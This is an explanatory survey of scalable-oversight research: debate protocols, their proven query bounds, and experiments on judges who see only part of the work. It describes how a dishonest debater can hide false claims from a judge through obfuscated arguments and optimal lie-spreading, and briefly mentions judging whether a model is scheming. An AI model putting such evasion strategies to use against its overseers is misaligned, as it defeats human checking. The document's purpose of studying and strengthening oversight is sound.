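*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by returning to cross-examination, this time with debaters whose computing power is limited. The debate is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem. If human judgments are clear-cut, the judge has to make only a fixed number of them, however long the argument is.

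Because Alice has to write out every step, Bob can go through them one at a time and find the error. In the RSA example, Alice could no longer just claim that a range contains no factors. Checking every candidate would mean writing out about 10³⁰⁸ divisions, which is impossible.

For a debate to find the faulty step, someone has to be able to write an argument of manageable length in which a person could check every step, and often nobody can. Barnes and Christiano point out that an experienced physicist may be justifiably 90% sure of an answer without being able to give reasons that a layperson could verify. The physicist's confidence may come from having seen many similar problems.

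Human judgments are also often uncertain. For example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a review of whether caffeine helps students learn, which must exclude studies with clear flaws. For each study, Alice states the probability that a person would see such a flaw, say 75%. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

The number of human judgments needed then grows with *K*², where *K* measures how strongly small shifts in human judgment affect the final answer. If every judgment's probability shifts by at most ε, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than *K* × ε. Even when *K* is 1, the published protocol's constants require about 20 million judgments of the disputed step, because the raters' average has to be accurate enough to reveal a difference of one in 600. A tighter proof could probably reduce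 this number a lot.

If a conclusion needs all of its *T* steps to hold, *K* is about *T*. The protocol saves work only when *K* is well below the square root of *T*, so once judgments are uncertain, a debate about a long chain of necessary steps takes more judgments than having people check every step.

### Estimating instead of locating the error

For a large program, writing everything out would mean explaining how and why each part works, in enough detail to answer every possible objection in advance. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, therefore went back to recursive debate and gave Bob an easier job. The main theorem of their original version contained an error, which a version from July 2026 corrects. In the corrected protocol, each round has four steps:

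1. Alice, the prover, divides the current claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each sub-claim is true. These probabilities can depend on whether the earlier sub-claims are true.
3. Alice picks a sub-claim and predicts whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. That sub-claim becomes the current claim.

After each division, the scoring compares Bob's earlier probability for the claim with the one implied by his probabilities for its sub-claims. Alice gains if the two differ in the predicted direction and loses if they differ in the opposite direction. In the last round, the judge settles the claim, and Bob's probability is compared with the judge's answer. The stakes rise every round, so Bob loses more when a lie is exposed than he has gained from it so far.

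Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten sub-claims, and nobody knows which one of them is false. Bob can answer that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. Each sub-claim then has a 90% chance of being true, but the main claim has no chance, as Bob said from the start. If Alice picks a sub-claim and predicts that 90% is too low, she has a 90% chance of gaining 10 points and a 10% chance of losing 90. On average, she gains nothing from hiding the error, although Bob never finds it.

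The proof shows that for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can produce probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth. But it constructs this Bob by repeatedly comparing the probabilities with the correct answers, which nobody has, so it doesn't show how to train one. Bob's computation in the proof also includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* sub-claims, which is about a billion for ten sub-claims. Guan and Hou (*When Debate Fails*, 2026) ran a small experiment with one-billion-parameter models and found that the honest behaviour the theory predicts did not emerge.

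An honest Alice must also be able to win, which requires a condition called stability. Suppose Alice divides a true claim into 100 sub-claims, all true and all necessary. A dishonest Bob can again answer that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. His probability for each sub-claim is then only 1 percentage point too low, but his probability for the main claim is 100 points too low. Alice can point only to tiny errors, so Bob gets away with denying a true claim.

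In the corrected version, an argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the sub-claims can never cause an error of more than ρ × ε in the probability of the main claim. In this example, ρ is 100. The original definition was stricter, because it required errors to shrink from the sub-claims to the main claim. The corrected one allows them to grow, but with *d* rounds, it takes on the order of ρ^*d* debates to get a useful training signal. If Bob challenged sub-claims at random, it would take about *q*^*d*.

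A dishonest Alice can't benefit from an unstable argument, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as a condition for usefulness, not for safety. They also show how to make an argument stable by taking a vote among enough independent pieces of evidence. But the protocol can't check that the evidence is independent, and if it isn't, safety is at risk too.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) summarised the protocol for other alignment researchers. Barnes praised the technical work but replied that it should not much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. A judge could always avoid being fooled by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part was doing so without also rejecting long honest arguments, and stability excludes many of those, including proofs in which every step has to be correct. Irving agreed and hoped for more experiments with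 human participants.

Barnes was responding to the original, stricter definition. The corrected one doesn't exclude such proofs outright, but if a conclusion rests on a thousand necessary steps, the number of debates is still on the order of a thousand, so the objection seems to hold there too. Irving also acknowledged in the discussion that the guarantee depends on Bob knowing roughly what Alice knows. If Alice were a much stronger model, Bob might have no defence.

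### Choosing which sub-claim to check

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a simpler protocol in which Bob doesn't estimate any probabilities. Alice divides the claim into sub-claims and states which of them are true. An aggregator agreed on beforehand turns these answers into a verdict on the claim. Bob then measures how sensitive the verdict is to errors in the answers. If it is more sensitive than an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks one sub-claim by weighted random choice, and the debate continues with that one. After *d* rounds, the judge settles the last sub-claim.

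The measure is called fractional block sensitivity. Suppose Alice argues that a drug is safe. The agreed rule requires one large trial to be sound and at least two of three small trials to support the claim. Alice states that the large trial is sound and that all three small trials support the claim. A sensitive block is a set of answers that would change the verdict if all of them were wrong. Her answer about the large trial is a sensitive block by itself, and so are her answers about any two of the small trials.

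Bob gives each sub-claim *i* a weight *tᵢ* of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. Subject to that, Bob makes the total as small as possible:

ρ = smallest possible *t₁* + *t₂* + … + *t_q*, where the weights in each sensitive block total at least 1.

This is a linear program, a problem in which both the quantity to minimise and the conditions are simple sums. Here, the large trial needs a weight of 1 and each small trial needs ½, so ρ is 2.5.

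Bob picks each sub-claim with probability *tᵢ*/ρ, which is 40% for the large trial and 20% for each small one. If the drug doesn't meet the rule, Alice must have given a false answer about the large trial or about at least two small ones. Either way, Bob picks a false answer at least 40% (1/ρ) of the time. If he picked each of the four trials equally often, he would catch a false answer about the large trial only 25% of the time.

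Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program with the same best value. Here, the dual puts weights on the blocks instead of the sub-claims. The goal is to make the total weight as large as possible, while the blocks containing any one sub-claim have a combined weight of at most 1. A weight of 1 on the large trial and ½ on each of the three pairs also gives 2.5, which confirms that Bob can't manage with a smaller total.

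These block weights also show how best to hide a false answer. A dishonest Alice could lie about the large trial 40% of the time and about each pair of small trials 20% of the time. There is then a 40% chance that she lied about any given trial, so Bob can't raise his chance of finding a lie above 40% by favouring any of them.

Fractional block sensitivity equals the ρ in the corrected definition of stability, so the October protocol handles the same arguments as prover-estimator debate. Its guarantee is stronger because it holds for every question, not just on average, and because Bob's strategy doesn't have to be tailored to Alice's. The calculation can still be hard, because with 99 sub-claims and an arbitrary rule there could be more sensitive blocks than any computer could list. But for simple rules such as a majority vote, a person can work out the weights by hand.

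### Ninety-nine papers

In Li and colleagues' main example, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers in a field are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 of them meet both conditions. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers meet them, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 answers are false. Bob gives each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17, which makes ρ equal to 66/17, or about 3.9. Checking one of the 66 papers at random reveals a false answer with a probability of at least 17/66, or about 26%.

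If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, one false answer is enough to change the verdict. Each of the 50 papers then needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50 and Bob's chance may be as low as 2%. If all 99 papers must support the claim, ρ is 99.

Exaggerating doesn't help a dishonest Alice. If she states that all 99 papers support a claim that most of them don't, at least 50 of her answers are false, and Bob has a better than even chance of finding one. The best way to deceive Bob is to claim a bare majority, which is why the protocol limits ρ. With a limit of 4, Alice needs at least 66 supporting papers, so an honest Alice with 65 would lose even though the claim is true.

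In these examples, ρ is the number of answers that could be wrong divided by the fewest errors that would change the verdict. One error can change the verdict under either a bare majority or a unanimity rule, but Bob has 50 answers to check in the first case and 99 in the second.

The same reasoning works over several rounds. Suppose the current claim is false but Alice has said that it is true. Correcting all of Alice's false answers about the sub-claims would change the verdict, so those answers form a sensitive block, and their weights add up to at least 1. The total weight is at most ρ, so Bob picks one of the false answers with probability of at least 1/ρ. The next round then starts from another false answer, and the argument repeats. After *d* rounds,

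P(the judge finds a false answer) ≥ (1/ρ)^*d* = ρ^(−*d*).

This holds whatever strategy Alice uses, and Bob never needs to know which answers are false. But defeating obfuscation requires limiting the number of rounds as well as ρ in each round. The recipe that Barnes and Christiano describe has only two claims per round, so ρ is 2, yet after ten rounds Bob's chance of reaching the false claim is 1 in 1,024.

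Suppose the argument about the papers has three levels. Each paper's reliability depends on 99 sources, and each source's reliability depends on 99 observations that a person can judge, which makes 970,299 observations in all. If the same rule and the same margin apply at every level, ρ³ gives the approximate number of queries to the judge:

| Rule at each level | Fewest errors that change the verdict | ρ | Queries at depth 3 (ρ³) |
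|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, with 66 of 99 in favour | 17 | 66/17, about 3.9 | about 60 |
| Majority, with 50 of 99 in favour | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 must hold | 1 | 99 | about 970,000 |

Each debate ends with one query, and catching a dishonest Alice should take at most ρ³ debates on average. A 95% chance of catching her requires about three times as many, or roughly 175 in the first case. In the last case, the judge would need fewer queries to look at every observation once.

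### Why no other protocol needs far fewer queries

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound for checkers that can use human judgment only by asking questions and getting answers. Any checker that gives the right verdict with probability of at least 1 − δ needs at least

(1 − 2δ) × ρ^*d*

queries. For 95% reliability, the three cases in the table need at least 53, 112,500 and about 873,000 queries.

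The proof uses the best strategy for hiding false answers, as in the drug example. Over *d* levels, a dishonest Alice can choose what to lie about so that each observation has at most a ρ^(−*d*) chance of being false. A checker who looks at *m* observations then has at most an *m*/ρ^*d* chance of seeing a false one. A checker who sees no false observations sees exactly what an honest argument would have shown, and so has to give the same verdict. The bound holds even if the checker can read the entire argument and has an honest Bob to help, but it assumes that the observations are all different. If all 99 papers relied on the same observation, the checker would need only one query.

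This lower bound counts the judgments Bob looks up as well as the judge's, so it is consistent with cross-examination, in which the judge needs only 23 queries for a million gates. Li and colleagues note that doubly-efficient debate could settle the whole three-level argument with a single question to the judge, but someone would first have to work through all 970,299 observations. If Bob can predict each human judgment accurately and with little computation, human effort can therefore stay small in all three cases, while the total amount of computation varies. Otherwise, a better protocol would have to use more information about how people reach their judgments. Some single-prover proofs save work by using the internal details of the checking program, but nobody has such a program for human judgment.

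The three cases in the table have the same dependency graph. It is a tree in which each claim depends on 99 others, so its treewidth is 1. Linking the sub-claims that jointly support a claim, as in building a junction tree, raises the treewidth to 99 in all three cases. Yet the number of queries differs by a factor of more than 16,000. For debates of this kind, the sensitivity of the aggregator predicts how many queries checking takes, and neither measure of width captures that sensitivity.

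It may therefore make sense to check each part of an argument with a method suited to how sensitive that part is to mistakes. In their paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply machine-checked Lean proofs for mathematical sub-claims, where one wrong step ruins the conclusion. The debate could then focus on claims that rest on many separate pieces of evidence, where a few mistakes do little harm.

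## What happened when judges saw only part of the work?

Debate theory assumes that once debaters narrow a dispute to one claim, a judge can settle it without knowing much about the rest of the argument. In experiments with ordinary prose, judges often couldn't do this because the facts they needed were scattered across the whole work. They did better when they had access to all of it but only a few questions to answer.

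### One step of an argument at a time

The most direct test is *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), in which William Saunders and colleagues at Ought divided arguments about Roger Ebert's film reviews into single steps. An expert read each full review and wrote a claim that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. Whether or not the claim was true, the expert then built the best case for it from sub-claims, each supported by short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined each step.

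The judges never saw the review. Some saw the main claim and its sub-claims, and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if every sub-claim was true. Others saw one sub-claim with its quotations and rebuttals, and estimated how likely it was to be true. At least four people judged each step, and the aggregator accepted the main claim only if every step passed. For comparison, other judges saw only the main claim, with no evidence, or a simpler tree in which the quotations supported the main claim directly.

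The analysis covers 49 trees and 2,722 judgments. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that were accepted.

| Evidence | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| One level | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
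| Two levels | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The first two rows include two trees that the last row leaves out. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51, so the evidence helped, but not by much. With two levels rather than one, judges accepted one more true claim and one fewer false claim, a difference that could easily be chance.

The researchers also chose the passing thresholds after seeing the data, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 0.8. At two levels, a step passed if its most sceptical judge, or one close to it, gave it a probability of at least 23%. Under a more ordinary rule, which required at least 50% from the judge a quarter of the way up from the most sceptical, accuracy fell to 0.59 and precision to 0.60. The results depended this much on the rule because judges of the same step disagreed widely.

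The experiment had no group of ordinary judges who read the whole review, so it compared some evidence with none and doesn't show whether checking in pieces works better than reading the review. The reviews were about a page long, while each tree with two levels of evidence took about 32 judgments on average.

### Evidence that wouldn't fit into a quotation

One false claim was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". The expert supported it with two quotations, which call the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and say the film is about "slumming brats". A judge who sees only these words would reasonably think of teenagers. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, which is clear from several remarks elsewhere, including one that a member of the group is a college graduate.

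Ought describes the general pattern with probabilities. For a false claim *S*, a short quotation *q* and the full text *t*,

P(*S* given *q*) > 0.6, but P(*S* given *q* and *t*) < 0.1.

The second expert knew that such claims were false but had only about 200 characters for a rebuttal. Sometimes 300 would have been enough. In other cases the relevant context was spread across a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and no short quotation could replace it. The expert had found the error but lacked the space to explain it, whereas in an obfuscated argument nobody can find the error.

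Whether the quotation supports the sub-claim also depends on everything else in the review that might change the quotation's meaning, so this step has a wide interface. The dependency graph doesn't show this. It looks sparse, because it is a small tree with a single edge from the quotation to the sub-claim.

Missing evidence was also hard to point out with quotations. Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread worldwide despite a ban in China. The sub-claims established that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited about its spread. But the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history, not its politics. Judges missed this gap, and the second expert couldn't point it out because a quotation can't show that something is missing. Under the ordinary threshold, judges overlooked missing evidence in eight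 of the nine false claims that passed.

Scattered evidence also made true claims harder to support. One review praised a film by describing a series of small humiliations its heroine suffers. The paragraph as a whole is clearly positive, but no single sentence conveys much about the film's quality. Of the twelve true claims that failed, six did so partly because the evidence was indirect or ambiguous.

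Ought proposed building larger trees and letting the second expert write rebuttals in their own words. Wei Dai, commenting on Evans (2020), *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, thought the results were inconclusive and could find no further experiments. The staff who built the trees also knew the study's purpose and chose claims that suited small trees, so the method would probably have done worse on claims chosen independently.

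### Programming in relay and summarising books

Ought had already seen people struggle with missing context when solving problems together. In late 2018 it asked 103 volunteer programmers to work on mathematical programming puzzles in relay, as Goldhaber and Evans (2020) describe in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. Each person had ten minutes with the shared notes and code before handing over to someone who had never seen the puzzle. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The volunteers started 40 puzzles, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four.

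On the longest attempt, 41 people worked in turn and made substantial progress, but a one-line bug remained at the end. One participant explained that finding a bug often requires understanding both the puzzle and the code, which left little of the ten minutes for fixing it. The same person sometimes opened a ten-page document and ran out of time while reading it. Progress was easiest when somebody had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, because the next person could do it without understanding the puzzle.

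According to Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018), the relay's rules imposed a time limit but didn't require anyone to split the problem. The relay therefore tested handing work over more than dividing it up. Goldhaber and Evans also point out that the players were inexperienced and might have developed better strategies with practice.

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied a fixed division of labour to a much longer task, summarising whole novels. They trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise short sections, then groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. People rated each summary only against the text or summaries it came from, so they could give feedback without reading the book. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting data from people who had read entire books would have cost more than 50 times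 as much per example.

Two people read each of the 40 popular books from 2020 used to test the system. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, as some human summaries did, but on average the model did much worse than people. Summaries of whole books scored well below the individual summaries that went into them, because mistakes at each level carried through to the next.

Some mistakes came directly from lost context. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. The system did pass along earlier summaries, but an early summary can omit a detail that becomes important only later, as often happens in mystery novels. Summaries can also miss a growing resentment between two characters when it consists of many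 hints, each too small to include in a chapter summary.

The model could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, so it had to process the text in pieces. Current models can read a whole novel at once, which makes the marriage mistake avoidable. But a judge that can read everything may still fail to examine all of it.

### Giving the reviewer the whole repository

Most early systems for automated code review showed the model only the changed lines, perhaps with a little surrounding code. Trębacz reports that when OpenAI gave GPT-5 access to the full repository and let it run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. People judged the model's comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. Because the model gained both abilities at once, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing more code.

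Even the full repository leaves out some things that matter, and the reviewer has to guess them. In a talk about the same system, Trębacz gives the developer's intentions and the environment in which the program runs as examples. The experienced engineers OpenAI hired to grade the reviewer also found it hard to tell whether a comment was right when they weren't responsible for the code. Trębacz dismissed some comments too, then found after an hour's investigation that the model had been right.

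### Splitting the questions instead of the evidence

A judge can be shown the whole work but asked only some of the questions in each call. Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026) call this sharding and tested it in *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*. One test used an AI system's attempt to replicate a research paper. Experts had graded the attempt against a long list of criteria. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, always received the full attempt.

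Kappa measures the judge's agreement with the experts and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.604 when the judge decided all 116 criteria in one call and 0.789 when the judge divided them among several calls. A single call given as much computation as all the separate calls combined scored 0.598. *Graph of Verification* also found that models caught more errors when they judged one paragraph at a time, but it did not control for computation.

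The problem was the list of criteria, not the length of the submission. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) similarly found that accuracy fell when a prompt combined several science questions that models could answer reliably one at a time, although nearly all the responses stayed within the models' context limits.

In one comparison, grouping 32 criteria in each call worked better than judging one criterion per call, with a kappa of 0.86 rather than 0.73. Grouping also needed only about a twenty-third as much input, because every call has to include the submission.

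The benefit varied with the task and the judge:

| Task | Effect of dividing the questions |
|---|---|
| Research replication, 116 criteria | Kappa rose from 0.604 to 0.789 |
| Legal documents, with the full contract in view | Kappa rose from 0.612 to 0.655 |
| Clinical trials, 22 questions, weaker judge (Haiku 4.5) | Kappa rose from 0.340 to 0.416 |
| Clinical trials, 22 questions, stronger judges | No clear benefit |
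| Up to 64 separate code changes | No benefit, or slightly worse |

These results are almost the opposite of what the narrow-interface hypothesis seems to predict. Separate code changes have few dependencies, but dividing them didn't help, because a capable judge could already handle them together. Dividing helped most with criteria that required understanding the whole submission, probably because each call still included all of it and no context had to pass through a narrow interface. The experiment divided only the judge's workload, whereas the hypothesis is about dividing the evidence.

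Akinwande and colleagues also tried splitting individual criteria into smaller checks. With a mid-sized judge, this raised agreement (kappa) by 0.118 on one dataset whose criteria broke down into parts the judge could verify. It lowered agreement in most other combinations of dataset and judge, including those involving legal documents and clinical trials. Whether a criterion divides cleanly therefore seems to matter more than how small the pieces are.

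*Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) makes a similar distinction between tasks, though its models were performing the tasks, not judging work. It compared nine models, from one with half a billion parameters to Claude Fable, on five tasks. On four of them, an ordinary program could take over enough of the work that small and large models did about equally well. The fifth task, naming an unlabelled shape from a description of its features, didn't break down into simpler parts, and accuracy rose from 67% for the smallest model to 100% for the strongest ones.

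### Judging critiques

Another way to reduce a judge's work is to have someone else criticise the answer first. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether adding layers of criticism makes judging easier. They gave 32 graduates multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations, 64 in each of five subjects. Two people answered a question, two others read both answers and wrote critiques, and a fifth read everything and gave a final answer.

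Five people's work went into that final answer, so Wen and colleagues compared it with majority votes that took about the same total effort.

| Subject | One person's answer | Vote among answers | Vote among critiques | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 81.8% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 79.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
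| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 78.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service test | 69.7% | 83.6% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

The second layer of criticism improved on a single answer by 12 to 24 percentage points, but extra effort accounts for most of that. Its lead over a vote among critiques was at most four points, or about three questions out of 64. Wen and colleagues tried a third layer in two subjects, and it added another six points in English and three in mathematics.

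The same people then judged answers and critiques by AI models that outperformed them at the task. On hard mathematics questions, people alone got 44% right and Qwen2.5-72B got 63%. People who read two of the model's answers got 69%, and those who also read its critiques got 70%. With another layer of critiques, accuracy fell to 66%. Reading the answers clearly helped, but adding critiques did not reliably improve accuracy further.

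Models gained little from criticising themselves. When Qwen2.5-14B critiqued one correct and one incorrect answer to a difficult question, it reached the right conclusion only 55.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it did so about 1% of the time. Extra layers of critique can't help much if the critic mostly repeats what it has read.

In all these experiments, the judge of a critique could still see the question, the answers and any earlier critiques. Recursive critique directs a judge's attention without removing context, so its results don't show whether a judge could manage with less of it.

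Asking a model to organise the evidence before judging it has a similarly limited effect. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), four models judged claims with conflicting evidence and often gave one-sided verdicts. Having them first list the evidence for and against each claim corrected at most about half of these verdicts. It also led them to report conflict where there was none. In one count, it removed 17 one-sided verdicts but added 11 false findings of conflict.

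### Letting an opponent supply the missing context

Experimenters often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer and the judge can ask questions. Some of these experiments hide a source text from the judge, much as Ought hid the reviews. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that, in earlier experiments, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. Without that advantage, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. One likely reason is that debaters give the judge missing context. Zhang and colleagues note that in human consultancies, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to point out that evidence.

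*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested whether debate could correct what people already believed about COVID-19. Participants' accuracy in judging claims rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. Among people who started with mainstream views, consultancy lowered accuracy by 7.5 points.

Carro and colleagues recruited judges for 507 decisions about little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. The gain from debate was large, but it left judges only 7.6 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where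 accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that rise was not statistically significant in their own test.

Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that fall could be due to chance. A short debate can supply missing facts, but it can also persuade a judge to abandon a correct answer.

### Do most hard problems resist being split up?

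The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in 2022 that people are bad at dividing intellectual work, and that alignment plans that depend on dividing it are therefore likely to fail. His main evidence came from ordinary working life. A business owner who understands contract law will usually get a better contract than an owner and a lawyer working together, because the lawyer doesn't fully know what the owner wants. A product designer who can program will similarly do better than a designer and a programmer. Companies mostly haven't solved this problem, despite having strong financial reasons to do so.

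Wentworth accepted that some work, such as production lines, divides well, and was more hopeful about mathematics. But aligning an AI system by dividing up every question would work only if nearly every part could be divided, and a single important exception could ruin the plan. Wentworth had expected Ought's relay to fail for this reason. An engineer in the discussion added that a team of ten works because its members constantly explain things to each other. If a hundred people replaced them, each with a tenth of the time, nobody would understand enough to notice that a problem with a laser is best solved by changing an algorithm.

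Defenders of factored cognition replied that AI systems differ from companies. Wei Dai argued that economic theory attributes many of the inefficiencies of organisations to people having different interests, which copies of one AI system might not have. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, added that developers could design an elaborate method of cooperation once and use it in every copy, while a company has to train each employee. Shah had also predicted that the relay would go badly, because ten minutes is hardly enough to explain a difficult problem. He would have been more optimistic about half an hour. On this view, Ought deliberately chose a severe test, so the relay's failure is weak evidence about easier conditions.

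The experiments count against the argument from shared interests. The same model wrote every summary in OpenAI's book project, and no copy had any reason to mislead another, yet the summaries still turned a dance into a marriage proposal. Ought's relay players all wanted to solve the puzzle too. In both cases, some participants lacked information that others had. Wentworth had made the same point about small start-ups whose staff share a goal but still struggle to coordinate.

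Shah's argument about time and methods has more support. Longer context windows have removed the limit that caused the marriage mistake, and with sharding, a well-designed division of labour can beat a single judge that uses the same amount of computing. Formal proofs show that even very hard work can be checked in parts when the interfaces between those parts are exact.

Nobody has tested a representative sample of hard problems, so this evidence doesn't show whether most of them divide well. Wentworth's examples are also mostly about producing work, which can be harder to divide than checking it. The relay players had to find a solution, while a judge is given one to check.

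Many questions in AI safety research will probably stay difficult however finely people divide them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how much an experiment on one AI model shows about whether a newer model is scheming. Experts may disagree about this, and the uncertainties in different pieces of research may be correlated, which makes the verdicts hard to combine. According to the paper, splitting is still worthwhile as long as each piece is easier to judge correctly than the whole. The claim about high-school activists didn't meet that condition, because judges could have settled it more reliably by reading the entire review than by judging two short quotations.

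## How can someone decide whether and how to split the checking?

Whether to split a check depends on what the output leaves unstated, how much each judge must know about the other pieces, and how many mistakes the conclusion can survive. Someone can work these out before the checking starts, in six steps:

1. List the pieces and what each one relies on.
2. Mark the hidden quantities.
3. Look for a small separator.
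4. Write each interface and test whether a judge can use it.
5. Ask how many errors would overturn the conclusion.
6. Choose local checks, checks of larger blocks or a holistic check for each part.

Nobody seems to have tested these steps together as one procedure, but there is separate evidence on most of them.

### The tutoring analysis with twelve claims

Suppose the AI system that analysed the tutoring programme adds four claims to its original eight:

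| Claim | Relies directly on |
|---|---|
| 1. The file covers 4,000 pupils, 2,000 of them in the programme | 11 |
| 2. 1,700 programme pupils and 1,900 others have a final score | 1, 11, 12 |
| 3. The two groups started level | 2, 11, 12 |
| 4. The programme pupils gained 6 points | 2, 11, 12 |
| 5. The others gained 2 points | 2, 11, 12 |
| 6. The extra gain was 4 points | 4, 5 |
| 7. The programme caused the extra gain | 3, 6, 11 |
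| 8. Each extra point cost £50 | 7, 11 |
| 9. The extra gain was the same for girls and boys | 2, 11, 12 |
| 10. The extra gain was the same in urban and rural schools | 2, 11, 12 |
| 11. "Programme pupil" has the same meaning throughout | none |
| 12. The analysis treats final scores of zero the same way throughout | none |

The graph now has 26 of the 66 possible edges, mainly because nine claims rely on claim 11 and six on claim 12. Both are assumptions that the analysis doesn't spell out. "Programme pupil" could mean anyone who was offered a place, attended at least once, or finished the course. The system could have kept zeros as real scores, dropped the rows containing them, or used resit scores instead. A third hidden quantity, the reason some pupils have no final score, matters for claim 7.

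Someone should also check the list of dependencies, since a missing one can hide a conflict. *Recursive Oversight Decomposition* proposes supervising how the evidence is divided and comparing several divisions to reduce the bias of any one model. It reports no results yet.

Removing claims 2, 11 and 12 splits the rest into four parts: claim 1, claim 9, claim 10, and the group of claims 3 to 8. No part contains a loop, so the three removed claims are both a separator and a cutset. The numbers in claim 2 are explicit, so a judge has to reconstruct only the two assumptions.

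### Three ways to deal with hidden quantities

The easiest remedy is to have the system write out the hidden values. In this example, that takes two sentences, and each of the twelve claims then needs only one check. If the system states a definition it didn't use, the counts and averages probably won't match the data file, so a program can catch the mistake.

If the system can't supply the definitions, the judges can fix the two assumptions and check the rest under each setting, as in cutset conditioning. Two assumptions with three values each give nine settings, so checking all ten claims under every setting would take 90 checks. But only claims 2, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10 depend on both assumptions and need nine checks each. Claims 1, 7 and 8 depend only on the meaning of "programme pupil" and need three each. Claim 6 is a subtraction and needs one. The total is 54 + 9 + 1 = 64 checks.

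The analysis can be right only if all the claims pass under the same setting. The authority can also recompute the gains under all nine settings. If the programme pupils gained more under all nine, the authority can accept that conclusion without knowing which definitions the system used. This becomes impractical with more assumptions, since five assumptions with three values each give 243 settings.

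The third remedy is to merge linked claims into a block. A judge who sees claims 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7 together can notice the uneven drop-out, which neither of the first two remedies reveals.

Each block should contain the parts that depend on one another, even if they are far apart in the text. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) looked for conflicts between the rules in documents that describe how an AI model should behave. Methods that went through the rules section by section found one real conflict, between two rules in the same section. A method that grouped rules by the behaviour they govern found three, but nearly 99% of the 221 possible conflicts it reported were false alarms. The paper's own method reduces false alarms by making the model show that no exception elsewhere in the text resolves the conflict.

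Blocks can also be too large. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Pro found 50% of planted errors when it received one document at a time, 60% in small batches and 2.8% in large batches. With large batches it also reported errors that weren't in any document, including a "telepathic squirrel". People, too, often miss contradictions between distant passages in long texts, according to psychological research cited in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026).

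### Planting errors to test a split

An evaluator can measure what a checking scheme misses by planting known errors in a sound output and counting how many the judges miss. In the tutoring analysis, changing the 6 in claim 4 to a 7 would plant an error inside one piece. Dropping zeros in claim 4 but keeping them in claim 5 would plant an error between pieces. Deleting the row counts from before and after the removals would plant an omission.

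Errors between pieces are the most important ones to plant, because local checks are most likely to miss them. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) describes a test with 16 contradictions, each between two distant sections of a long document, where neither section is wrong on its own. The test also includes clean copies of the documents so the evaluator can count false alarms.

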